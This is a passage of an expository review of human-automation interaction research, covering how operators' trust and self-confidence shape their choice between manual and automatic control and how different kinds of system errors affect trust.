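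People may also have good reason to explain the two kinds of error differently. A dispatcher often knows why she made a mistake. If she misread a street name, she can read more carefully next time. She can't see why the planner chose a bad route, and unless the software changes, it will probably choose that route again in the same circumstances. But if neither she nor the planner could have foreseen a burst water main, she would be wrong to excuse herself for it and blame the planner. An experiment could test for this double standard by giving participants the same external cause for manual and automated errors and checking whether trust still falls further than self-confidence.

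Dzindolet and colleagues propose that self-serving biases like these make people likely to overestimate their own ability. However, participants in the face-matching experiment by Carragher and colleagues underestimated their own accuracy. People can excuse each of their errors and still underestimate themselves overall, for example because a task feels difficult. Overconfidence can therefore explain the preference for manual control in some tasks but not in all.

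### Staying in manual control when it fails

People could also prefer manual control because they are already using it. In Gao and Lee's model, this inertia is equally strong in manual and automatic control, but an experiment with the simulated pasteurisation plant suggests that operators are slower to leave manual control than automatic control.

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, introduced faults that affected either manual or automatic control. Operators switched to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances interfered with manual control. The rest kept working by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure of the simulated process.

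Operators needed as many keystrokes to enter a manual command as to engage the automation, so the effort of switching does not explain why they stayed in manual mode. Lee and Moray conclude that operators were biased towards persisting with manual control. They expect people to be reasonably good at taking over from a faulty automatic controller but less good at using an available one when they need help.

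However, the automatic and manual faults may not have been equally severe. An operator has to take over if the automatic controller cannot work at all, while one struggling by hand can still hope that the next adjustment will succeed. A fair comparison would need faults that reduce performance equally in both modes and leave both usable.

Operators may also have misunderstood the problem. When a pump does not respond properly to manual commands, it is natural to suspect the pump, and a broken pump would not respond properly to the automatic controller either. An operator who thinks this has no reason to switch to automatic control, even if she is losing confidence in her ability to cope. She may also be reluctant to hand over a process that is already out of control, because she would then have to work out whether the automation was making things better or worse.

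Operators' self-confidence may have changed too little to make them switch to automatic control. In the pasteurisation data that Gao and Lee report, it fell only slightly when faults impaired manual control. This is consistent with de Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis's finding that manual errors had the weaker effect. If an operator loses little confidence after making errors in manual control, the T-SC rule itself predicts that she will stay in manual control, and the bias is in how she judges her own performance.

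### When manual control is a reasonable choice

Calling manual control an error assumes that the only goal is to get as many trials right as possible. Outside the laboratory, people have other goals, and some of them justify choosing the less accurate option.

Practice is one reason to work by hand even when the automation is more accurate. Suppose a dispatcher who is right 70% of the time could reach 85% by planning ten routes herself, while the automated planner stays at 80%. Over those ten routes, she would get at most one fewer right than the planner, on average. After that, she would average one more good route than the planner in every 20, so she would make up the loss after 20 routes. Even if she never overtakes the planner, she may need the skill when it breaks down. Practice can't bring these later benefits in an experiment with six free choices and no later tasks, although participants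 may still choose manual control out of a habit that serves them well elsewhere.

Responsibility can also make people prefer manual control. A dispatcher who has to explain every late car to her manager may prefer mistakes whose reasons she knows. An auditor may regard judging a company's bonds as her professional duty and feel that it would be negligent to leave the job to a formula, even a more accurate one. Whether this is reasonable depends on what the client wants. Her reluctance hurts a client who wants the best prediction, but may not hurt one who wants somebody to take responsibility for the judgment.

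Wanting control is sensible when control is useful. A dispatcher who draws a route herself knows which bridge it depends on and can react quickly if the bridge closes. In the plant, an operator who runs a pump by hand can immediately change its flow for reasons the automatic controller doesn't take into account. The students in the coupon experiments had no such advantage if their answers were already final.

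Researchers could measure how strongly these reasons affect people's choices by varying the system's advantage until people choose each mode equally often. For example, dispatchers might know that they are right 70% of the time, yet only half of them might use a planner that is right 80% of the time. Their preference for manual control would then offset a advantage of ten percentage points in accuracy. The researchers could then remove possible reasons one at a time. For instance, telling participants that they will never do the task again would remove the reason to practice. If the required advantage shrank to three points, the wish to practice would explain most of the preference.

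Another approach is to take some of the decision away from the operator. Van Maanen, Klos and van Dongen (2007), in *Aiding Human Reliance Decision Making Using Computational Models of Trust*, developed models to support or make the decision about whom to rely on. In laboratory and simulation experiments, performance was significantly better than when operators made this decision alone. Such a model can correct appraisal errors if it keeps a more accurate record than the operator. It would also overrule a dispatcher who wants to practise, unless its designers had given practice some value. A dispatcher who dislikes leaving routes to a planner may also dislike, even more, letting another program decide who plans them.

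## What a system's errors do to self-confidence

People's own mistakes lower their self-confidence only a little, but a system's mistakes may affect it differently. Suppose a dispatcher accepts the planner's route and the car gets stuck in traffic. She now has a reason to trust the planner less. Her self-confidence might rise because she thinks she would have chosen a better route, or fall because she blames herself for accepting one she should have questioned. It might also stay the same, because the planner drew the route and its failure isn't evidence about her own ability.

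These effects lead to different choices if the operator chooses the next mode by comparing her trust with her self-confidence. In the invented example below, she rates her trust at 7 and her self-confidence at 6 before the error. With k = 1 and no personal bias, the logistic formula gives a 73% chance that she uses automatic mode. The error then lowers her trust to 5.

| Effect on self-confidence | New self-confidence | T-SC | Chance of automatic mode |
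|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by contrast | 7 | −2 | 12% |
| Does not change | 6 | −1 | 27% |
| Falls as much as trust | 4 | +1 | 73% |
| Falls more than trust | 3 | +2 | 88% |

When a planner's error makes an operator more confident in herself by comparison, she switches to manual control more readily than she would from the loss of trust alone. If she blames herself for the error, her self-confidence falls, which can offset the effect of losing trust in the planner. With strong enough self-blame, the failure leads her to use the planner more.

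A dispatcher who uses an automated route planner can be confident that she could plan a good route alone, or that the route she and the planner produced together is good. Only the first is self-confidence in the sense that matters for control allocation. A bad planner makes the joint routes worse but doesn't make her worse at planning, so an error can justify less confidence in the joint result without justifying less self-confidence. Participants who are asked only "How confident are you?" could be rating either kind.

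### Chess players who blame themselves

The best-known evidence for self-blame comes from Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*. Participants accepted or rejected suggestions from an AI that sometimes performed well and sometimes poorly. The task used chess positions and the AI's performance changed without notice, according to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the project, *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*.

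In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain how poor AI performance lowered participants' self-confidence. After each decision, participants learned whether it was right. Their self-confidence rose when it was right and fell when it was wrong. When the AI got worse, more of the joint decisions were wrong, so participants received more negative feedback. Those with low self-confidence were then more likely to accept the AI's next suggestion. Chong and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which people blame themselves for the AI's mistakes and keep relying on it.

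An invented example shows how the cycle could work. A player finds the right move in 60% of positions and accepts half of the AI's suggestions, without being able to tell good ones from bad. While the AI is right 80% of the time, 70% of her final moves are right. If the AI's accuracy drops to 20%, only 40% are right. If she judges herself by these results, she will think she has become much worse, even though she would still get 60% right on her own. If she then accepts 70% of the suggestions as a result, her success rate drops to 32%, which seems to confirm her low opinion of herself.

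Some of this blame is justified. A player who accepts a terrible move from the AI has failed to notice that it was terrible, and she may reasonably become less confident in her ability to judge suggestions. But finding moves alone is a different skill, and she needs to estimate that skill to decide whether she would do better without the AI.

In the chess study, people's self-confidence, not their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its advice. This would make the cycle hard to escape, because noticing that the AI has become worse would not stop people from following it. Other experiments, including the 2026 delegation experiment by Biswas and colleagues, found that both kinds of confidence matter. Perhaps chess players rely less on their general opinion of the AI because they can judge the particular move on the board.

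The same project also had participants use an AI's suggestions to help them design a truss, a framework of bars like those that support bridges and roofs, that was as strong as possible for its weight. In this task, confidence in the AI made people more likely to accept its suggestions and self-confidence made them less likely to, as the T-SC rule predicts.

At first, the AI's accuracy did not affect the designers' self-confidence. When its accuracy changed, their self-confidence fell, whether the AI had become better or worse. Self-blame for bad results can explain the fall only when the AI got worse. According to Carnegie Mellon University, designers often drew wrong conclusions from feedback. An unannounced change may also have unsettled them, because their way of working with the AI no longer produced the results they expected.

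### A model in which trust and self-confidence affect each other

If bad joint results lower self-confidence, researchers need to model trust and self-confidence together, rather than model them separately and subtract one from the other at the end. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) presents a model in which each belief can influence the other from one trial to the next.

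They fitted the model to data from 340 people in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, who played an online game. Players steered a penguin across the screen with the mouse, trying to be fast and avoid six obstacles. Before each of ten trials, they chose whether to switch on an "automation assistant". After each trial, they rated their trust and self-confidence from 0 to 100. The assistant only multiplied the player's mouse input by a number between 0.7 and 1.5. A low number might help a player who oversteered but hinder one who was already doing well. The number stayed the same for five trials and then changed.

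#### States, inputs and equations

In the model, trust and self-confidence are each either low or high, which gives four possible states. Researchers cannot observe these states directly, so they use the model to infer them from the player's choice to use the assistant and from her self-confidence rating. The model has three inputs, which can combine in 18 ways: whether the player's collisions decreased, increased or stayed the same from the previous trial, whether she was faster or slower, and whether the assistant's multiplier was low, medium or high.

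One equation describes how the states change:

P(T′, SC′ | T, SC, a) = P(T′ | T, SC, a) × P(SC′ | T, SC, a)

T and SC are the current levels of trust and self-confidence, T′ and SC′ are the levels on the next trial, and a is the combination of inputs. T′ and SC′ each depend on both T and SC, so the same bad trial can affect trust differently in confident and unconfident players.

Another equation connects the hidden states to what researchers can observe:

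P(R, C | T, SC) = P(R | T, SC) × P(C | SC)

R is whether the player uses the assistant, and C is whether she rates her self-confidence as low or high. After each observation, the model updates the probability of each state by Bayes' rule. Suppose each of the four states has a probability of 25%, and the player then switches the assistant off. If we ignore her rating, the probability of low trust with high self-confidence rises to about 45%, and the probability of high trust with high self-confidence falls to about 5%.

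These numbers follow from the estimated chances that a player uses the assistant in each state:

| | Low self-confidence | High self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 51% | 10% |
| High trust | About 50% | 89% |

This pattern does not fit the T-SC rule, which predicts that people use automation most when trust is high and self-confidence is low. The rule also predicts about the same use when both are low as when both are high, but the model's estimates are 51% when both are low and 89% when both are high. In the model, trust strongly affects the choices of confident players and hardly affects those of unconfident ones.

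Williams and colleagues tested how well their model predicted use of the assistant, compared with the difference between players' trust and self-confidence ratings. On a measure where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the model scored 0.72 and the difference scored 0.58. However, the model has 152 parameters and can use a player's earlier choices, while the difference score used only the player's ratings. Lee and Moray's 1994 model also included past use of automation, so it would have been a fairer comparison.

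#### Whom players blamed

The estimated transitions suggest that whom players blame depends on their existing trust and self-confidence. When trust was high and a trial had more collisions and took longer than the one before, trust was more than 90% likely to become low if the multiplier was medium or high. Williams and colleagues conclude that these players blamed the assistant. When trust and self-confidence were both low, trust was at least 98% likely to become high after such a trial and self-confidence almost always stayed low, from which they conclude that these players blamed themselves.

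The evidence for self-blame here is weak, because self-confidence was already at the lower of its two levels and could not fall. The conclusion depends on the rise in trust, but in the same state trust was also 99.8% likely to rise after an improvement if the multiplier was low. When trust was high and self-confidence was low, trust was likely to fall after an improvement.

These swings may come from the way the model estimates trust. Its only evidence is whether players chose to use the assistant, and players with low self-confidence used it about half the time whether their trust was low or high. Their choices therefore provided almost no information about their trust or how it changed. The players' own trust ratings could have helped, but Williams and colleagues used them only to check the model afterwards.

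A simpler analysis of the ratings gives better evidence. Self-confidence ratings were 7.5 points lower for trials with one collision than for trials with none, and 23.5 points lower for trials with four. Collisions had no statistically significant relationship with trust in the assistant. Players apparently held themselves responsible for hitting obstacles, which makes sense because they were steering. The assistant never took control or made a visible mistake, so the game shows how people respond to poor joint performance, not to an obvious system error.

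At the same level of performance, self-confidence ratings also tended to be 2.4 points higher for every 10 additional points of trust. This could mean that each belief influences the other, or that some people choose higher numbers on both scales.

### Matching the AI's displayed confidence

An AI can also affect people's self-confidence when they don't compare its results with their own. In the 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, 270 people in the United States predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, education and occupation. They answered 40 questions alone, 40 with a machine-learning model and another 40 alone. The model was right on 80% of its questions and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%. Participants were right about 64% of the time without help.

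The AI advised some participants. For a second group, the answer given with more confidence counted, and a third group watched the AI make the decision. In every version, participants answered each question and rated their confidence in their answer before they saw the AI's, so the AI could have influenced these ratings only through earlier questions.

While participants worked with the AI, the gap between their average self-confidence and 80.4% shrank by 0.42 standard deviations. Some of this shift remained when they worked alone again. Their accuracy did not change, so the shift did not come from getting better at the task. The AI's role made no significant difference, but feedback on whether answers were right did. Without feedback, the gap shrank by 0.53 standard deviations and stayed smaller afterwards. With feedback, it shrank by 0.32, and the later difference from the starting level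 was not significant.

The gap between people's confidence and the AI's can shrink whether people become more or less confident, because someone at 65% and someone at 95% can both move towards 80%. A person who is right 64% of the time becomes overconfident if their confidence rises to 80%. Every group worked with an AI that was about 80% confident on average. A group whose AI displayed 60% confidence, or a group with no AI, would show more clearly that people were following the AI rather than getting used to the task.

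Li and colleagues' results suggest that an AI's errors might affect users' self-confidence indirectly, through the confidence the AI displays, although the study did not vary the number of errors. If an AI becomes less accurate and displays less confidence as a result, its users may become less confident too, even if they never notice an error. If it becomes less accurate but still displays 80% confidence, users' self-confidence may stay high, especially when they do not learn the right answers.

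### Confidence after advice from generative AI

In tasks such as writing or planning, there is often no single right answer, and people may not notice what an AI has left out. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) studied this with advice written by GPT-4. In two experiments in 2024, participants planned a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. The researchers had secretly removed important steps from the advice. Before and after planning each event, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7.

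The 200 people in the first experiment could choose whether to see the advice, and they asked for it on 81% of events. Higher confidence in the AI made a request more likely, and higher self-confidence made it less likely. The two effects were almost the same size, as the T-SC rule predicts.

After planning, people who had declined advice gained more self-confidence than those who had requested it. But they had chosen to work alone, so they may have differed from the others in many ways. So in the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to plan the middle two events with or without advice.

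Average self-confidence after planning did not differ between people who received advice and people who did not, although Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice raised it. Later ratings depended less on earlier ones with advice (slope 0.68) than without it (slope 0.79; p = 0.042). If the ratings are standardised, as in the first experiment, people who began one standard deviation below average ended about 0.11 standard deviations higher with advice than without it, and people who began one standard deviation above average ended about 0.11 lower. Advice may have reassured unconfident planners and made confident ones slightly less sure of themselves.

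Advice also had no detectable effect on self-confidence before the last event, which all participants planned alone. The small changes after the assisted events may therefore reflect participants' confidence in the plan they had just written with the AI's help, rather than in their ability to write the next one without it.

Most of the errors in the advice probably went unnoticed. People who received advice included 18% of the steps missing from it in their plans, while people who worked alone included 25% of those steps. Users who don't notice an omission have no reason to feel superior to the AI or to blame themselves. Greater confidence in the assisted plans would also have been partly justified, since they covered 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for plans written alone.

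#### Confidence in an agent's work

A small experiment with a newer system shows how much people's confidence in a result they produce with an AI system can depend on attitudes they bring to the task. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave their jobs. The participants used GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, as an agent that could write and run code.

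The data did not record who had left, so participants or the agent had to invent a substitute. By default, the agent tended to define leavers by the same information it later used to predict them. For example, it might label everyone with few meetings as a leaver and then find that people with few meetings leave. The resulting accuracy looks excellent but doesn't measure how well the model predicts who actually left. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 had made this mistake.

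Before the task, participants rated their trust in AI and how comfortable they were delegating data analysis to it. Those with higher scores were more confident in the quality of the finished work. The correlation was 0.68, but with 20 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Higher scorers' work was not measurably more complete or valid, but the validity analysis included only 17 people and could easily have missed a moderate relationship between trust and validity.

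The mistake could have lowered confidence only if people recognised it, and no novice did. The novices' confidence in the result is therefore weak evidence of how they would react to an error they knew about.

### When each effect occurs

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from what participants rated.

| Study | What people rated | Own ability or joint result |
|---|---|---|
| Chong and colleagues | Confidence in themselves while taking advice | Own ability, though joint results shaped it |
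| Williams and colleagues | Confidence in their "powers and abilities" after each game | Own ability in general, after games with or without help |
| Li and colleagues | Confidence in their own answer, and in the final answer when the AI was an adviser | Both, with separate ratings |
| Colombatto and colleagues | Confidence in planning an event, before and after | Own ability before the task, mixed with the joint result after advice |
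| Ma and colleagues | Confidence in the quality of the output | Joint result |

The evidence best supports a fall in self-confidence. This seems to happen when people help make the decision, learn that the result was bad, and cannot easily separate their own contribution from the system's. The chess study meets all three conditions. But they may not be sufficient. In Holland and Neyedli's 2025 colour task, participants saw the correct answers and did worse as the aid got worse, yet their self-confidence did not change, perhaps because a wrong guess about coloured squares bothers people less than a mistake in chess.

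A system's errors can also leave self-confidence unchanged. The truss designers' self-confidence did not depend on the AI's accuracy when it stayed constant, and the event planners mostly overlooked what the advice had left out. People with long experience of a task, like the drivers who knew Seattle, may also have firmer beliefs about their own ability, but none of these studies tested whether experience protects self-confidence from a system's errors.

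There is little direct evidence that a system's errors raise operators' self-confidence by making them compare themselves favourably with the system. In the pasteurisation data that Gao and Lee report, self-confidence rose when operators took over during automation faults, but successful practice at manual control could explain this instead. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny (2025) found that people became more confident in their own creative ability when they saw work they believed came from generative AI rather than from a human peer. This suggests that people do compare themselves with AI, but the effect depended on who they believed had made the work, not on mistakes in it.

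To separate contrast from self-blame, researchers need to know what people would have done without the system. A dispatcher has good reason to become more confident in her planning if her own route was right and the planner's was wrong, even if she gave up her route for the planner's, but not if both routes were wrong. In one group of the 2025 income experiment, 45 people gave their own answer, saw the AI's, chose a final answer and learned which of the three were right. They rated their self-confidence again on the next question, so the data could show whether it rose after they had been right and the AI wrong, and whether it fell after they had given up a correct answer because of the AI's.

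## Why some errors cost more trust than others

Suppose two route planners each get ten routes in 100 wrong. One fails on long trips at rush hour, and the other sometimes sends a car down a street that every local driver knows is a dead end. A dispatcher will probably trust the second planner less, although their error rates are equal. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, Sanchez objects that earlier research mostly looked at the error rate and almost ignored when errors occur. How much trust an error destroys can also depend on what the user expected, how easy the task looked, and whom the user blames.

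### Expecting a machine that hardly ever fails

The earlier Fort Sill experiments showed that people often start with a high opinion of a machine. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three experiments in which students at Cameron University again looked for camouflaged soldiers with the help of an automated aid. The students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, the students trusted and relied on it more.

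High expectations can explain why trust falls a long way, but not why it ends up too low. Suppose a student expects the detector to be right 93% of the time and another student to be right 77% of the time, and each belief carries as much weight as ten observed answers. If both then get five of ten pictures right, her estimates should fall to about 72% for the detector and 64% for the other student. Her trust in the detector has fallen further, but she should still prefer it to the other student.

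Distrust of a reliable aid makes more sense if she thinks that a machine either works or is broken. Say she gives the aid a 90% chance of working and assumes that a broken one is right half the time. The effect of the first error then depends on how often she thinks a working aid is right:

| Belief about a working aid | Expected accuracy before the error | Expected accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
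| Right 99% of the time | 94% | 57% |
| Right 90% of the time | 86% | 76% |

If an operator believes that working aids hardly ever fail, a single error should raise her estimate of the probability that her aid is broken from 10% to 85%. If she knows that even working aids make mistakes, the same error should raise it only to 36%. Explaining why an aid might err could therefore protect trust, because the operator would know that an error doesn't necessarily mean the aid is broken.

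However, in the 2003 experiments, the explanation increased trust and reliance even when the extra trust was unwarranted. A good explanation should make users more selective about when they rely on the system. If a dispatcher learns that the planner's map leaves out bridge closures, she can check the routes that cross the river and worry less about the others. But an explanation may also reassure her about the planner in general, and the designer of a bad planner can give a plausible reason for its errors as easily as the designer of a good one. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing an explanation that identifies the risky cases with an equally plausible one that doesn't.

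### Errors on easy tasks

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested whether people lose more trust in an automated aid when it fails at something they find easy. Participants looked for targets with the aid's help. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds. In both experiments, people who saw errors on easy trials trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. They also needed less evidence before reporting a target, and they performed worse overall.

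Errors on easy cases are easier to notice. If the aid overlooks a soldier standing in the open, the user can see the mistake without any feedback, but she may never learn about a soldier it missed behind a bush. Users may also assume that a machine that fails at easy cases will fail at hard ones too, just as a person who cannot add two-digit numbers probably cannot do calculus.

That assumption can mislead operators, because what is easy for a person need not be easy for a machine. In a hypothetical set of 50 easy and 50 difficult pictures, a participant working alone gets 49 of the easy ones and 30 of the difficult ones right. One aid makes 20 errors, all on easy pictures, and another makes 20 errors, all on difficult pictures. With the first aid, she could answer the easy pictures herself, follow the aid on the rest and get 99 right. With the second, she could get 80 right by following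 it throughout. The first aid is far more useful to her, provided that she keeps trusting it on the difficult pictures. Madhavan and colleagues' participants instead lost trust in such an aid on difficult pictures.

#### A test with generative AI

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) also expected errors on easy tasks to reduce reliance on a generative AI tool more than errors on hard ones. They showed 577 US adults the tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams from written prompts. Depending on the group, the tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. The researchers controlled these errors, so the results do not measure any real product's accuracy. Participants guessed before each result whether the tool would succeed, and saw a summary of its performance at the end.

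Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, for which they would write the prompts themselves. A correct diagram earned them 50 cents. The computer drew a random price for each task, and only participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. This gives people a reason to bid what the chance is worth to them, since the bid determines whether they buy but not how much they pay.

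Participants bid an average of 27 cents after one error in ten, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who cared only about average winnings would bid 50 cents times the probability of success, so these bids correspond to success rates of 54, 48 and 42%, although participants had just seen rates of 90, 70 and 50%. They may have disliked the risk or doubted their own prompts. Still, the implied success rate fell by only 12 percentage points when the observed rate fell by 40.

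Participants bid 23 cents on average when the errors had been on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they had been on hard ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161), but the experiment could have missed an effect that matters. The estimate was about 1 cent, with a standard error of about 1 cent, so a true difference of 3 cents is still plausible. Two additional errors lowered bids by about that much.

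#### Why the results may differ

In Madhavan and colleagues' study, participants used the aid while doing the task themselves, so an error on an easy target could be obvious from what they had just seen. In Anthis and colleagues' study, participants watched demonstrations and learned about every error, easy or hard. If errors on easy tasks reduce trust more mainly because people are more likely to notice them, the difference should shrink when people notice all errors.

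Average bids could also hide an effect. Someone who concludes that a tool fails at simple diagrams but can handle complex ones should bid less for the simple ones and more for the complex ones, which may leave her average unchanged. Madhavan and colleagues looked at the difficult trials separately, so they could see distrust spreading from easy errors to harder tasks.

Easy errors may affect people's beliefs more than their bids. Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Papenmeier and colleagues (2022) and Raux and Dreyfuss (2025), in which people thought a system was less accurate if it had failed on an easy task. In their own experiment, easy errors reduced agreement with general statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" more than hard errors did. This is weak evidence, because the reported p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-sided test and the two-sided value would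 be about 0.07. A gap between beliefs and behaviour also cannot fully reconcile the experiments, because easy errors in the 2006 study made people disagree with the aid more often as well.

An exploratory analysis found a larger effect among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. After five easy errors, they bid 9 cents less than people who followed AI daily or weekly, who may already know that it can fail at simple tasks and do well at hard ones. But the standard error for this comparison is about 1 cent, as small as for the whole sample, even though the comparison uses only part of one of the six groups. The analysis probably treated each person's eight bids as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

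### False alarms and misses

A warning system can give a false alarm, warning of a danger that isn't there, or it can miss a real danger. In the invented example below, two systems warn dispatchers about traffic jams. Jams occur on 20 of 100 trips, and each system makes ten errors.

| | Ten false alarms, no misses | Ten misses, no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Warnings | 30 | 10 |
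| Share of warnings that are right | 67% | 100% |
| Trips without a warning | 70 | 90 |
| Share of those trips without a jam | 100% | 89% |

False alarms give the dispatcher a reason to check a warning before acting on it, but no reason to doubt the system when it is silent. If the system misses problems but gives no false alarms, she can act on every warning but has to keep watching the traffic when there are no warnings. A single trust rating would combine her trust in the warnings with her trust in the silence, so two dispatchers who both rate their system at 6 out of 10 might use it in opposite ways.

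The same number of errors makes warnings less reliable than silences, because warnings are less frequent. If 20 of 100 trips meet a traffic jam, a system that gives ten false alarms but misses no jams is wrong in a third of its warnings. A system that misses ten jams but gives no false alarms is wrong in only a ninth of its silences. If only ten trips met a jam and each system made five errors, a third of the first system's warnings would still be wrong, but only about 5% of the second system's silences.

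False alarms are also harder to overlook than misses. A false alarm interrupts the dispatcher, and she soon finds out that the road was clear. She discovers a miss only if she hears about the jam. This may be partly why Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse.

However, a system that users trust more is not necessarily more useful. If a needless detour adds five minutes to a trip and a jam adds half an hour, a dispatcher who always follows the system loses 50 minutes to the ten false alarms and five hours to the ten misses. A designer can usually trade one kind of error for the other by changing how much evidence the system needs before it warns. Because a jam causes a much longer delay than a detour, the designer should accept many false alarms, but users may then stop acting on the warnings.

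The evidence that people react differently to misses and false alarms is mixed. Schuler's analysis of alarm experiments suggests that people take account of how often an alarm is right when it sounds and how often it is right when it stays silent. But in Madhavan and colleagues' second experiment, misses and false alarms had similar effects. In the Battelle driving simulator, reports that missed heavy traffic lowered trust only slightly more than false reports of it.

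The nature of these tasks may explain the similar effects. A participant searching for targets must answer on every trial, so a false alarm doesn't interrupt anything and a miss doesn't lead her to look away. But when an operator watches other equipment until an alarm sounds, false alarms divert her attention from it and misses can leave her unaware of a danger.

Trust in one signal could still affect trust in the other. A dispatcher who takes a false alarm as a sign of bad software may also start to doubt the system's silence, even though the system has never missed a jam. To detect this, researchers would need to record how often she acts on warnings and how often she checks the traffic when there is no warning, instead of asking only how much she trusts the system.

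### Errors by a machine and errors by a person

A driver who chooses a bad detour herself usually dismisses the mistake, but she may stop using a navigation system that sends her on the same detour. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) use a similar example in *Algorithm Aversion* to introduce five studies of how people react to a statistical model's errors. They use "algorithm" for any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule, and "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm.

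In the first study, 361 people at a university laboratory predicted how successful business school applicants had been, in percentiles relative to their classmates. Some first saw 15 forecasts by the model, some made 15 themselves, and some did both, learning the true result after each forecast. A control group skipped this stage. Participants then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

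People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The same happened when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which the model's average error was about half theirs. It also happened when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. In the smaller airline study, the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model outperform them, but it was in a replication with 1,036 participants.

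After making their choice and their final forecasts, participants in the first study rated their confidence in both forecasters from 1 to 5:

| Forecasts seen beforehand | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

People lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but seeing their own errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in algorithms more quickly than in humans who make the same mistake. But in these studies the model's errors were different from the humans' and generally smaller, and people had expected more from the model. A stricter test would show all participants the same forecasts, telling half that a model made them and the rest that a person did.

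Some loss of confidence in the model was also justified. The bonuses imply that its forecasts were within five percentiles of the truth only about 18% of the time, compared with 14% for participants' own. Participants who had expected an accurate model were right to think less of it, but wrong to conclude that it forecast no better than they did.

The loss of confidence does not fully explain the choices either. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model's forecasts. An intent error would produce the same preference, but the preference also appeared when the human was a stranger, which pride in one's own work can't explain. Pride may still add to the preference, since participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, although this comparison is between separate studies.

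#### A change in self-confidence alone

The second study came close to changing self-confidence without changing trust, which experiments with automation faults cannot do. All 206 participants saw both the model's forecasts and their own, but the researchers paid them by different rules. One group earned money for every forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, which made success much easier. Its members were more confident than the other participants in their own forecasts (3.20 against 2.67), but about as confident in the model's (2.84 against 2.73). They were less likely to choose the model, as the T-SC rule predicts.

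The payment rule changed what counted as success as well as what people believed, so it is an imperfect test. Participants also gave the ratings after choosing, so some may have reported more self-confidence to justify their choice.

#### Letting people make small corrections

In these studies, participants had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) relaxed this rule. They asked 288 people to predict 20 high school students' results on a mathematics test and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% of participants who could not change the model's forecasts chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule ten of the 20.

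More people chose a model when they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a second study with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to ten percentiles, 71% with five and 68% with two. An adjustment of two percentiles does little to reduce an average error of 17.5, so people can't have wanted it mainly for accuracy. Participants who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors and earned more, because more of them used the model.

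Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result, but not necessarily much. The instructions may have enlarged the effect. Participants had to type a sentence about their condition to show that they understood the rules, and one group typed that they would "not be able to change the model's estimates". Typing this may have made them object more to the restriction.

In the first two studies, participants knew the model was imperfect but had not seen it make errors. In the third, 818 people made ten forecasts with the model and learned how well they had done before choosing a method for ten more. Those who had been free to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied, more likely to believe the model was better than they were, and more likely to use it again. Allowing small corrections therefore still helped after people had experienced the model's errors.

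People also prefer adjustable forecasts when the forecasts come from a person. In an additional study, participants were more willing to use the forecasts of a previous participant, who was no expert, if they could modify them. For a dispatcher, the result suggests a middle option between manual and automatic mode. She might accept more of the planner's routes if she could change the last few streets, even if her changes did not make the routes faster.

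#### Do people avoid algorithms in general?

People can prefer algorithms at first and turn away from them after seeing them err, as the students at Cameron University did. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, which seems to contradict algorithm aversion. But they also point out that the 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, and that others have cited it as if it showed how often people use algorithms in general. Most of the participants in the 2015 paper chose the model when they knew nothing about its performance.

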